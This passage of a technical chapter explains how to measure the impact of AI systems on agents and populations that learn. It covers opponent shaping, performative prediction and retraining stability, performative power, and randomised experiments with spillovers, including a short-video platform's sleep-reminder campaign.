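Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, optimise for this end point. They treat the other agents' policy parameters as part of the state of the world, with an update function that determines how each encounter changes them. The AI infers both from the actions it observes. It then maximises its average reward over an unlimited future,

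$$\rho = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right],$$

in which any finite period of adjustment eventually counts for nothing.

They tested it on a game in which two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The opponent was a Q-learner that started out preferring Stravinsky. An agent trained on the average reward kept choosing Bach. It earned nothing until the opponent's estimate for Stravinsky fell below its estimate for Bach, and 2 a round after that. An agent that also modelled the opponent's learning, but discounted future rewards, often settled for Stravinsky.

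Discounting limits how long it is worth waiting. If choosing Stravinsky gives the agent a reward of 1 a round from the start, while choosing Bach gives 0 for $n$ rounds and 2 afterwards, waiting is better only if $2\gamma^n > 1$. With a discount factor of 0.9 the agent will wait at most 6 rounds, and with 0.99 at most 68. An impact measure that discounts the future misses slow adaptation for the same reason. But one that uses only the long-run average leaves out losses during the transition. If the porter loses pay for three years while he adjusts, and then recovers, the average shows no harm.

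Kim and colleagues prove that the long-run outcome doesn't depend on where the agents start, provided that random variation, which gradually dies away, keeps every policy reachable from every other. The theorem doesn't apply to the courier, because it never retries a road it has rejected. An analyst who applied the theorem anyway would miss the lasting harm from a temporary fleet.

### Opponent shaping in 2025 and 2026

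*Opponent shaping* means choosing one's own behaviour to steer how others learn. LOLA does this by differentiating through the other agent's learning update. A second family of methods, which began to appear around 2022, avoids that differentiation by treating many of the other agent's updates as one long episode and learning by trial and error which behaviour yields high reward over the whole episode.

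The second approach now works with language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, two copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, play repeated games in trials of five episodes with 20 rounds each. One copy, the opponent, updates its weights after every episode. The other, the shaper, updates only at the end of the trial, so it learns from how its play affected four or five of the opponent's updates. The table gives the opponent's average payoff per round.

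| Game | Facing another naive learner | Facing a shaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | 0.03 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper paid most for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper gets 3.96 and the opponent does worse than if both had always defected. Changing the shaper's payoffs turns the opponent's loss of 0.90 into a gain of 1.86. The size of an AI's influence on a learner is therefore not enough to tell whether the learner benefits. These results come from two-action games with one small model, and the agents couldn't talk to each other. Communication might make shaping easier or harder.

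Weis and colleagues found that shaping can emerge without any assumption about the other agent's learning rule. They froze one of their sequence models, which adapt to an opponent during play, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the model by exploiting its readiness to adapt, and took the larger share of the reward. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained only with another learner, or that received information identifying their opponent at the start, ended up defecting.

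Other recent shaping methods require different knowledge of the other agent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses Advantage Alignment, which doesn't need derivatives of the other agent's update. It adjusts the estimated benefit of an action by how good the action is for the other agents, weighted by how well the agent's own earlier actions turned out. It can handle more than two agents and partial information. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) steers the other agent's beliefs instead of its policy parameters. This brings shaping closer to modelling how the other agent reasons, but in the more complex games, where players have hidden roles, results depended heavily on the quality of the value estimates.

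*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) goes further by using trial and error to discover the update rule itself. After each match, a network takes the agent's own record of play and payoff table and adjusts the agent's chances of each action in each situation. Training covers whole lifetimes of 100 matches, 40% of them against copies of the agent, 40% against naive learners and the rest against opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. The network is fixed in deployment, and it never receives the opponent's parameters, policy, rewards or learning rule. The resulting agent had the best average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, some of which have access to their opponents' policies or parameters. An AI can therefore influence how others learn without containing an explicit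 model of them that an auditor could find and remove.

### Testing a learner model

A learner model can fit all the available data and still be wrong about the next version of the AI. Suppose an analyst has watched the courier during the month with the fleet and wants to know how far the courier moves its estimate after each trip. The true step is halfway, or 0.5, but any step between about 0.36 and 0.58 would also make it leave the main road on day 3 and lose 220. Setting aside some of the days as a test doesn't help, because all of these models predict every day perfectly.

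The analyst instead needs to hold out an AI policy, which means testing the model on a fleet whose behaviour is not in the data. Suppose the new fleet drives on day 1 and every third day after that. With a step of 0.5, the courier's estimate for the main road never drops below 13, so the courier stays on that road and loses 12 on each of the ten fleet days. With a step of 0.58, the estimate falls to about 12.5 on day 4 and the courier leaves the road permanently. If the analyst has chosen 0.58, the predictions compare with the truth as follows.

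| Days since the new fleet arrived | Actual loss | Predicted loss | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| 14 | 60 | 94 | 34 |
| 30 | 120 | 206 | 86 |

The model would pass a four-day test, so the analyst should report the error at several horizons, including the one at which the impact figure will be used. The table should also include the frozen-policy prediction as a benchmark. Here, assuming that the courier never changes its habits gives a loss of 120, which is exactly right, so the learning model is less accurate than assuming no learning. It also helps to compare predicted and actual behaviour, as well as losses. On day 5 the model predicts that the courier will take the back road, but the real courier takes the main road, which reveals the mistake when the losses differ by only 7.

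Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, offer a way to predict the response to a nearby AI policy from data on the current one. Their aim is to help a learner adjust when another agent changes. For impact measurement, the learner is the affected agent and the agent that changes is the AI. Let $\theta$ fix the learner's policy, let $\kappa$ describe the other agent's behaviour, and let $J(\theta; \kappa)$ be the learner's return. At the learner's best policy the gradient of $J$ is zero, and it must be zero again at the best policy for a slightly different $\kappa$. It follows that

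$$\theta^*(\kappa + \Delta\kappa) \approx \theta^*(\kappa) + S\,\Delta\kappa, \qquad S = -H^{-1}M,$$

where $H$ is the second derivative of $J$ with respect to $\theta$, and $M$ is the mixed derivative with respect to $\theta$ and $\kappa$.

$M$ is a mixed derivative like the one in LOLA. LOLA multiplies this derivative by a step size to predict one step of learning, while Shi and colleagues divide it by the curvature of the return to predict where learning ends. For the porter, $M = 1$ and $H = -1$, so $S = 1$, which means that if the robot gives way 10 percentage points more often, he eventually holds the lift 10 points more often. With a step size of $\eta = 0.25$, he has made 25% of that change after one step, 68% after four and 94% after ten. Comparing these predictions with his actual behaviour at each point would test the step size and the end point separately.

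Computing $H$ and $M$ exactly in a long game requires tracing the effects of a change through every later move. Shi and colleagues trace the effects for a chosen number of moves and use a fixed estimate of the value of everything after that. They prove that the upper bound on the resulting error never rises as they trace more moves, and reaches zero when they trace the whole game. They tested the method on a chase in which the learner controls two attackers, one of whom secretly holds a key. Here $\kappa$ is how far a defender relies on its guess about which attacker has the key. On a small grid with 15 moves, the error fell as they traced more moves and levelled off at around 0.1%.

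On a larger grid with 60 moves, they changed $\kappa$ in six ways, by between 0.2 and 0.6, and traced the effects for a single move. Before any retraining, the adjusted policy earned between 0.21 and 0.66 more than the unadjusted one. This tests the prediction on a held-out policy with a frozen-policy benchmark, but it scores the predicted policy by how well it performs. An impact study would also need to measure how close the predicted policy is to the one learners actually adopt.

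The method requires a known model of how the learner's situation changes from move to move, and a learner whose best policy shifts smoothly. The courier's best policy instead switches abruptly, from the main road when the fleet drives on fewer than 7 days in 12 to the back road above that. If the fleet now drives one day in three, the sensitivity is zero, and the formula wrongly predicts that the courier will stay on the main road even if the fleet starts driving every day. Drivers who choose with some randomness, like those in the simulations by Jamróz and colleagues, respond smoothly, but a prediction from the slope at one day in three could still be far off for a fleet that drives daily.

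## Populations that respond to a predictive model

A town of couriers can be easier to predict than a single courier. They won't all abandon the main road at the same level of congestion, so the share that leaves changes gradually as congestion rises. An analyst can study how that share depends on the AI without modelling how any one courier learns. Research on *performative prediction* takes this approach to AI systems that make predictions. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about.

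*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of a self-fulfilling prediction and a self-negating one. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon return, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. If the outcome stays within a fixed range and varies continuously with the published prediction, at least one prediction will still come true after publication.

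### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning with a framework they first presented in 2020. Let $\theta$ stand for the numbers that fix a model. The *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}$ gives, for each $\theta$, the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of the data that people produce once that model is in use. A data point $z$ might contain a loan applicant's income, her number of credit lines and whether she repaid. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts $z$. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

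$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Stability is easy to check by collecting data while the model is in use, refitting the model, and seeing whether the new version does better on that data. Checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to every other model.

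### Repeated retraining

When data shift, firms usually refit the model to the latest data and redeploy it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to a single stable model under three conditions.

- The population is not too sensitive. If two models differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that amount. The difference between data sets is the average distance one would have to move the points to turn one set into the other.
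- The loss is smooth. A small change in a data point changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta$ times as much, so it can't suddenly pull the model in a new direction.
- The loss is strongly convex. As the model varies, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\gamma$, so every data set has one clearly best model.

The theorem requires $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. After $k$ rounds of retraining, the distance to the stable model is then at most

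$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|.$$

Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss $\beta y \theta$, which is linear in $\theta$ and so not strongly convex. The model's parameter $\theta$ must lie between −1 and 1, and people's outcome $y$ is $\varepsilon\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly they respond to the model. Unless $\theta$ starts at exactly 0, retraining makes it alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly people respond.

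Suppose people's average outcome is 10 plus half the published prediction, and a firm sets each new prediction to the latest average, which minimizes squared error on the latest outcomes. Each update halves the distance to the stable model, which predicts 20. A prediction of 0 doesn't affect outcomes in this example, so it can represent the world without the model.

| Published prediction | Average outcome | Prediction error | Effect on people |
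| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| 20 (the limit) | 20 | 0 | 10 |

When the firm first deploys a fitted model, which predicts 10, it sees only half the final effect. If people responded with nine tenths of the prediction instead of half, it would see only a tenth. When predictions are self-negating, the first deployment overstates the final effect. With a response factor of minus one half, the average goes from 10 to 5, then to 7.5 and 6.25, and approaches 6.67. The initial drop of 5 is half again as large as the final drop of 3.33.

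An analyst who knows that the response is linear can calculate the final average without waiting for it. The first two rows give the slope, so the final average is $10/(1-\tfrac{1}{2}) = 20$. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposes a similar method for firms. The firm deploys randomly chosen models, uses regression to estimate how the data shift with the model, and picks the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. The same regression can serve as an impact estimate, as long as the response is linear.

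When the response factor is above 1, repeated retraining never converges. At a factor of 1.2, the average goes from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keeps growing. A prediction of −50 would be stable, but each round moves the firm's prediction further from it. There is no final effect, so the analyst can only report the effect after a stated number of deployments.

### Stable models can have large effects

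In the table above, the prediction error falls to zero as the effect on people rises to 10. A firm that tracks only its errors would conclude that the problem is going away. Stability means that the model's predictions fit the data, which can be true even if the model has doubled the average outcome.

Miller and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the average outcome equals whatever the model predicts. Every model is then stable, even one that changes people a great deal. They mention that something like this can happen with exams, since a student who hears that she will probably do badly may stop studying. An auditor who finds that predictions match results therefore can't tell whether the model caused those results or they would have happened anyway.

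Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. Each toss has a feature $X$, which is 1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta X$, and the actual chance is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, so predicting a higher chance of heads raises the actual chance. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

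Let $\mu = 0.15$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Before anyone fits a model, the prediction is always 50%, and the coin comes up heads 65% of the time when $X$ is 1.

| Model | Predicted heads when $X=1$ | Actual heads when $X=1$ | Loss on the old data | Change from steering | Performative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best fit to the old data, $\theta = 0.15$ | 65% | 68.75% | 0.2275 | −0.01125 | 0.21625 |
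| Stable, $\theta = 0.2$ | 70% | 70% | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| Optimal, $\theta = 0.3$ | 80% | 72.5% | 0.25 | −0.045 | 0.205 |

The optimal model exaggerates. It predicts 80% and gets 72.5%, but the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

The last three columns use a decomposition that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give for any new model $\theta$ and current model $\phi$. Write $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$ for the loss of $\theta$ on the data that $\phi$ produces. Then

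$$PR(\theta) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

*Learning* means finding a model that fits people as they are, while *steering* means changing people so that the model fits them better. On the old data, the optimal coin model has a loss of 0.25, the same as always guessing 50%, so its entire advantage over that guess comes from steering. The stable model also steers, although nobody intended it to. Retraining ignores the steering term but still moves the coin from 65% to 70%.

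Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the population responds only weakly to the model and the loss changes slowly with the data. Miller and colleagues argue that the loss often changes too quickly for this guarantee to be useful, and they construct a problem where retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

### Performative power

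The steering term is in units of the firm's loss, so it doesn't tell us how far people have moved. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure that directly. Number the participants from 1 to $n$. Let $z_i$ be the present data of participant $i$, and $z_i^f$ what those data would be if the firm took action $f$. The firm's *performative power* is

$$P = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z_i, z_i^f)\big],$$

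where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions open to the firm and $\sup$ picks out the largest value. The distance can be whatever suits the question, such as the change in hours of video watched. An estimate of the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on $P$, which is how researchers have measured it on real platforms.

Performative power is an unusual impact measure because it compares the present with what the firm could bring about. It therefore captures the firm's potential influence and leaves out the influence it has already had. Suppose the firm can publish any prediction from 0 to 40, and everyone's outcome moves by half the change in the prediction. At the stable prediction of 20, the firm has already moved outcomes by 10 and could still move them by 10 in either direction, so $P = 10$. At a prediction of 0, it has had no effect, but $P = 20$ because it could still raise outcomes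 by 20.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little power $P$ has little to gain from steering the population. If it just trains on existing data, its performative risk is within $4L_zP$ of the optimum, where $L_z$ is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data.

To see what determines $P$, they turn to *strategic classification*, in which people change their features to get a favourable decision. A loan applicant with original features $x_{\text{orig}}$ chooses

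$$x_f = \arg\max_{x'} \big(\Delta\gamma\, f(x') - c(x_{\text{orig}}, x')\big).$$

Here $f(x')$ is 1 if the bank accepts her and 0 if it rejects her, $c$ is the cost of changing her features, and $\Delta\gamma$ is how much more the loan is worth to her than her best alternative. The model makes the usual assumption that changing her features doesn't affect whether she would repay.

Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records to simulate loan applicants who change their features to lower their predicted risk of default. The effort required grows with the square of the change, so each applicant shifts her adjustable features by $\varepsilon$ times the model's weights. The easier it is to change a feature, the larger $\varepsilon$ is, and the harder it is for retraining to converge.

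Even a monopolist's power is limited, because no applicant will spend more on changing than $\Delta\gamma$, the extra value she gets from the firm's service over her best alternative. If a loan is worth 100 to her and the alternative is worth 60, she will spend at most 40. Hardt and colleagues derive the bound $P \le 2L\,\Delta\gamma$ on the firm's power, where $L$ is the largest ratio of distance moved to cost. If distance is measured by cost, $L$ is 1 and the bound in this example is 80, because she may already have moved 40 in one direction and a new rule could move her 40 in the other. A monopolist has the most power if it can set a separate rule for each person, since under a common threshold, people who already pass or are too far below it have no reason to change.

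Competition between just two firms can reduce performative power to zero. In one model, both firms offer the same service and accept anyone above a threshold on a single score. In a symmetric equilibrium, each firm sets the lowest threshold at which it doesn't lose money. If one firm raises its threshold, applicants go to the other and face the same requirement as before.

But those applicants still put effort into reaching the threshold. Neither firm has any power over them on its own, although the two firms together clearly affect them. Adding up the firms' individual performative power would give zero and miss this joint effect.

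The coin shows the same thing with more firms. Hardt and colleagues consider a market where each participant picks one of $C$ firms at random, and all firms have the same loss. Applied to the coin, with each firm allowing for its own effect on the data, their equilibrium condition gives

$$\theta = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon(1 + 1/C)}.$$

A single firm chooses the optimal model, 0.3. With two firms, each chooses 0.24, and with ten, each chooses about 0.207. As the number of firms grows, their choices approach the stable model, 0.2, and each firm's power approaches zero, although their combined predictions still raise the coin's chance of heads from 65% to 70%. If the firms collude, they have a monopolist's power and choose 0.3 again.

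### Stability with any kind of response

For several years, proofs that retraining reaches stability assumed that people respond weakly and smoothly to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that any online algorithm with sublinear external regret reaches stability however people respond.

The result is about a mixture of models. Suppose the algorithm has deployed $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$, and let $\mu$ now stand for picking one of them at random. Then, on average over the data the algorithm happened to draw,

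$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta') + \frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

No single model would have done much better than the mixture on the data that the mixture produces. The proof works because external regret and stability are both defined by comparing models on fixed data. With gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts the model a little after each data point, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for convex losses.

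A mixture of models can be stable even while people's responses keep changing. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½, and 0 if it is higher. No single model is stable, and retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1. If the firm instead retrains on all past outcomes, starting from a prediction of 0, its predictions are 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching ½. The mixture of these models becomes stable, but the outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0 for as long as the firm retrains. The impact measured from any one deployment therefore depends entirely on which half of the cycle it falls in.

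Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. The theorem assumes that models come from a bounded set, and in some cases predictions stop growing mainly because of that bound. For example, with a response factor of 1.2 and a cap of 100 on predictions, a firm that retrains on all past data will eventually publish 100, and the average outcome will be 130. This counts as stable because no permitted prediction fits better. Farina and Perdomo also point out that stable models can still have the highest possible performative risk, and they leave open when stability and optimality coincide.

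### Populations that take time to respond

In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, the distribution map depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. This may not fit people who learn if the map describes their instant reaction, because they would respond differently to a model they have known for a year than to a new one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) interprets the map as the settled response, reached after an unspecified time. Traffic might settle within hours of a new navigation system's launch, but loan applicants might take years to work out what a bank rewards.

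Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add the missing memory. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model:

$$d_t = \text{Tr}(d_{t-1}; \theta_t).$$

In one of their examples, the population moves a share $\delta$ of the way towards its settled response in each round. With $\delta = 0.2$ in the earlier example, publishing the firm's first fitted prediction of 10 raises the average from 10 to 11 instead of to 15. The first deployment therefore produces a tenth of the final effect. If the firm retrains every round, the effect takes 44 rounds to come within 1% of its final size.

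Brown and colleagues also study a firm that waits for people to settle before it retrains. In this example, the firm would keep its prediction at 10 for 21 rounds, by which time the average is within 1% of its full 5-point rise. Waiting can reduce the number of retrainings but generally takes longer overall.

Memory can also prevent retraining from settling. Brown and colleagues prove convergence when $\varepsilon(1 + \beta/\gamma) < 1$, where $\varepsilon$ now limits the influence of both the model and the previous data. With squared error, this means $\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}$, whereas without memory any $\varepsilon$ below 1 is enough. In their example, the average is 1 plus $\varepsilon$ times the last average plus $\varepsilon$ times the prediction. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, each change in the model is 1.2 times the one before, so retraining diverges. Retraining can still settle when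 the condition fails, as it does for the slow population with $\delta = 0.2$.

The transition map answers part of the objection because it covers gradual adaptation. But the theory assumes $\varepsilon < 1$, which implies that a population facing the same model for long enough ends up in the same place wherever it started. So if the firm withdraws its model, people eventually return to how they would have been without it. The courier that never returned to the main road after the fleet left violates this assumption. Its memory is also missing from the data, since two couriers can take the same road every day and have different estimates of the other road.

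Groups may also adapt at different speeds. In a loan simulation by Brown and colleagues, one group responded to the current model, another to the previous model and a third to the one before that. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest. The gap then closed, so measuring only after the responses had settled would have missed it.

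The make-up of a population can also change. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), each group's data stay the same, but its share of the population depends on how accurate the model is for each group. Suppose two equal groups have average outcomes of 10 and 30, and the second shrinks to a fifth of the population. The overall average falls from 20 to 14, although nobody's outcome has changed.

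Some changes have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data in round $t$ as a blend,

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is an outside influence that changes over time and $\alpha_t$ is its weight. The stable model then moves too, and retraining can follow it only if it moves slowly. Outside influence can also help retraining settle. With $\alpha_t = 0.2$, a response factor of 1.2 falls to $0.8 \times 1.2 = 0.96$, which is just low enough.

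Drift makes before-and-after comparisons of a model's impact unreliable. In the example with a response factor of one half, suppose the outside influence has a weight of 0.2 and its average rises from 20 to 26 while the firm is retraining. People's average was 12 before the model and settles at 22. Without the model it would have reached 13.2, so the true effect is 8.8, but a before-and-after comparison gives 10.

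All these calculations assume that the population's response to the model is known. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Experiments in this field instead use invented response rules, sometimes applied to real data such as credit records.

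## Experiments on users and markets that adapt

A randomised experiment records how real people respond, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a rule for how they respond or learn. The analyst randomly assigns each participant to a *treated group*, which encounters the AI, or a *control group*, which doesn't. If the groups are large, they start out alike on average, both in their habits and in how they learn. Each group then keeps learning under its own conditions, so the difference between their average outcomes is an adaptive comparison over the length of the experiment. The control group also provides people who have never encountered the AI, which the courier's analyst lacked.

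The comparison fails if the treated group changes what happens to the control group. Let $z_j$ be 1 if participant $j$ is in the treated group and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ be the outcome for participant $i$. In general, $Y_i$ can depend on everybody's treatment. The *no-spillover assumption* is that it depends only on the participant's own:

$$Y_i(z_1, \dots, z_n) = Y_i(z_i).$$

*Spillovers* are effects that leak between the groups. Without them, the gap between the groups estimates the effect of treating everyone instead of no one,

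$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Y_i(1,\dots,1) - Y_i(0,\dots,0)\big].$$

With them, the gap can be far from this figure however many people take part.

### A control group that reacts

Suppose each courier in a town sets a weekly delivery price of £5 plus half of the previous week's average, so prices settle at £10. A software company then gives a random half of the couriers an AI pricing tool, which adds £2 to the price its user would otherwise have charged.

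In the first week, the treated couriers charge £12 and the control couriers £10. This raises the average to £11, so the next week the control couriers charge £10.50 and the treated ones £12.50. Prices eventually settle at £11 and £13. The gap is £2 in every week of the experiment, and it would be £2 whatever share of the couriers had the tool. But if the whole town had it, prices would settle at £14, £4 higher than without it. The experiment misses half the effect because the control group's prices rise too.

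The £2 does measure a narrower effect, which is how much one more courier's price would rise if he got the tool and the other couriers' prices stayed the same.

Spillovers can also make an effect look too large. Suppose the town has 1,000 jobs a week for 100 couriers, and a different tool makes its users twice as likely to win each job as couriers without it. If half the couriers have the tool, they get 13.3 jobs each and the others get 6.7. If all of them have it, they get 10 each, the same as before anyone had it, so the apparent gain of 6.7 jobs disappears. The gap can also shrink while only half have the tool. If the control couriers respond by working longer hours, and this makes them 1.5 times as likely to win each job as a courier with neither the tool nor the extra hours, the gap falls to 2.9 jobs. It falls because the control group is working more, but an analyst might conclude that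 the tool is becoming less effective.

### Designs that reduce spillovers

The pricing tool has a true effect of £4, so one can check what different designs would report.

| Design | Measured price rise |
| --- | --- |
| Treat a random half of the couriers in one town | £2.00 |
| Treat everyone except a random 5% | £2.00 |
| Treat whole towns and compare them with untreated towns | £4.00 |
| The same, but couriers give a fifth of the weight to prices in an untreated town nearby | £2.86 |
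| Switch the tool on and off for a whole town every week | £1.33 |
| Switch every eight weeks and drop the first four weeks of each block | £3.88 |

Randomising whole towns, or *clusters*, works when couriers react mainly to others in their own town. The fourth row assumes that couriers in the untreated town look across the border in the same way, and the estimate then falls well short of £4. The other cost is precision. Couriers in one town resemble each other, so each additional courier there adds less information. If a cluster has $m$ members whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ participants are worth only

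$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

separately assigned ones. Twenty towns of 100 couriers with a correlation of 0.1 give about as much information as 183 couriers. And some markets, such as a national social network, have no clean borders to draw clusters around.

A *switchback* design treats everyone in the market at some times and nobody at others, so it doesn't need a separate control group. As in online learning, short blocks are misleading when agents react slowly. Longer blocks solve this only if the reactions eventually fade. Eight-week blocks are nearly long enough for the pricing tool, but a year then holds only about three on-off pairs, and anything else that changed during those blocks can distort the comparison.

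A *holdout group* is a small group that goes without the AI for months or years after everyone else has it. Holdouts can reveal slow learning that a short trial would miss, but they don't remove spillovers. With a 5% holdout, the couriers without the tool charge £11.90 and the rest charge £13.90. A holdout also denies some people any benefits of the product.

Twitter kept nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a feed that showed the newest posts first, without personalized ranking. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this holdout group to measure how the ranking algorithm changed the reach of political messages. In six of the seven countries studied, the mainstream right gained more reach from the ranking than the mainstream left. The comparison holds fixed what politicians post. Politicians were writing for a platform where most readers had the ranked feed,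 and they might have written differently if no one had it.

A follow-up after the treatment ends shows whether people go back to their old behaviour, but spillovers can hide a lasting effect here too. If the company withdraws the pricing tool from the half of the couriers who had it, every courier charges £11 the next week. The gap between the groups is then zero, although prices are still £1 above their old level.

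### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

In many experiments, both the AI and the participants learn. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos of under about 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised these videos in the rankings between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

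Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 control users. During the campaign, treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole increase came from people who saw a reminder because of the experiment, their late-night use rose by 93%. Among users who never opened the app in the small hours, the two groups behaved alike.

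In the proposed explanation, the recommender (the system that picks each user's videos) had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and had little chance to correct its estimate. This is another example of the hot stove effect. Like the London Underground strike, the reminder forced a learner to try something it had been avoiding.

The users and the recommender then adapted to each other. Users watched the reminders, and the recommender revised its estimate of their tastes and changed their feeds. The users then stayed on the app longer, which gave the recommender more data. In the campaign week, late-night use, measured weekly, was 13.8% higher in the treated group. Eight weeks later, long after the boost had ended, it was still 3.6% higher. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

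Nobody outside the platform saw the recommender's internal estimates, so its learning has to be inferred from what it showed people. The best evidence is that the treated users' feeds changed well beyond the reminders. The share of videos about games rose by 3.9% relative to its former level and stayed up after the campaign, while the share about books fell by 2.4%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment gained the most. Users also became more likely to watch what the recommender offered, but this change did not follow the same pattern across categories. If the celebrities had acted as advertising and made people want more entertainment of that kind, the pattern should have appeared both in what the recommender offered and in how likely users were to watch it.

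The comparison between groups of users is also weak evidence for the theory. The theory predicts the largest change for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had most to learn about them. Their share of celebrity videos did rise most, by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two moderate groups, compared with about zero for the heaviest viewers, but the differences between these groups are not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues also cannot rule out that the reminders made people like the platform more, although viewing of live streams, which this recommender doesn't select, stayed the same.

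A stronger test would add two groups, one with reminders and one without, whose recommenders ignored all data from the campaign week. The difference between those groups would measure how the reminder affected users when the recommender had not learned from their response to it.

The experiment treated a tenth of users and let both learners adapt for nine weeks. The recommender pools data from all users, so some of what it learned from treated users probably reached the control group. Luo and colleagues argue that this makes their figures lower bounds. That follows if the control group's feeds moved in the same direction as the treated group's, as the prices did in the courier example. The effect of giving every user the reminder is harder to predict, because video makers might respond to the new demand. The experiment also cannot measure effects on families and employers, or effects over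 years.

### Changes too brief for users to learn from

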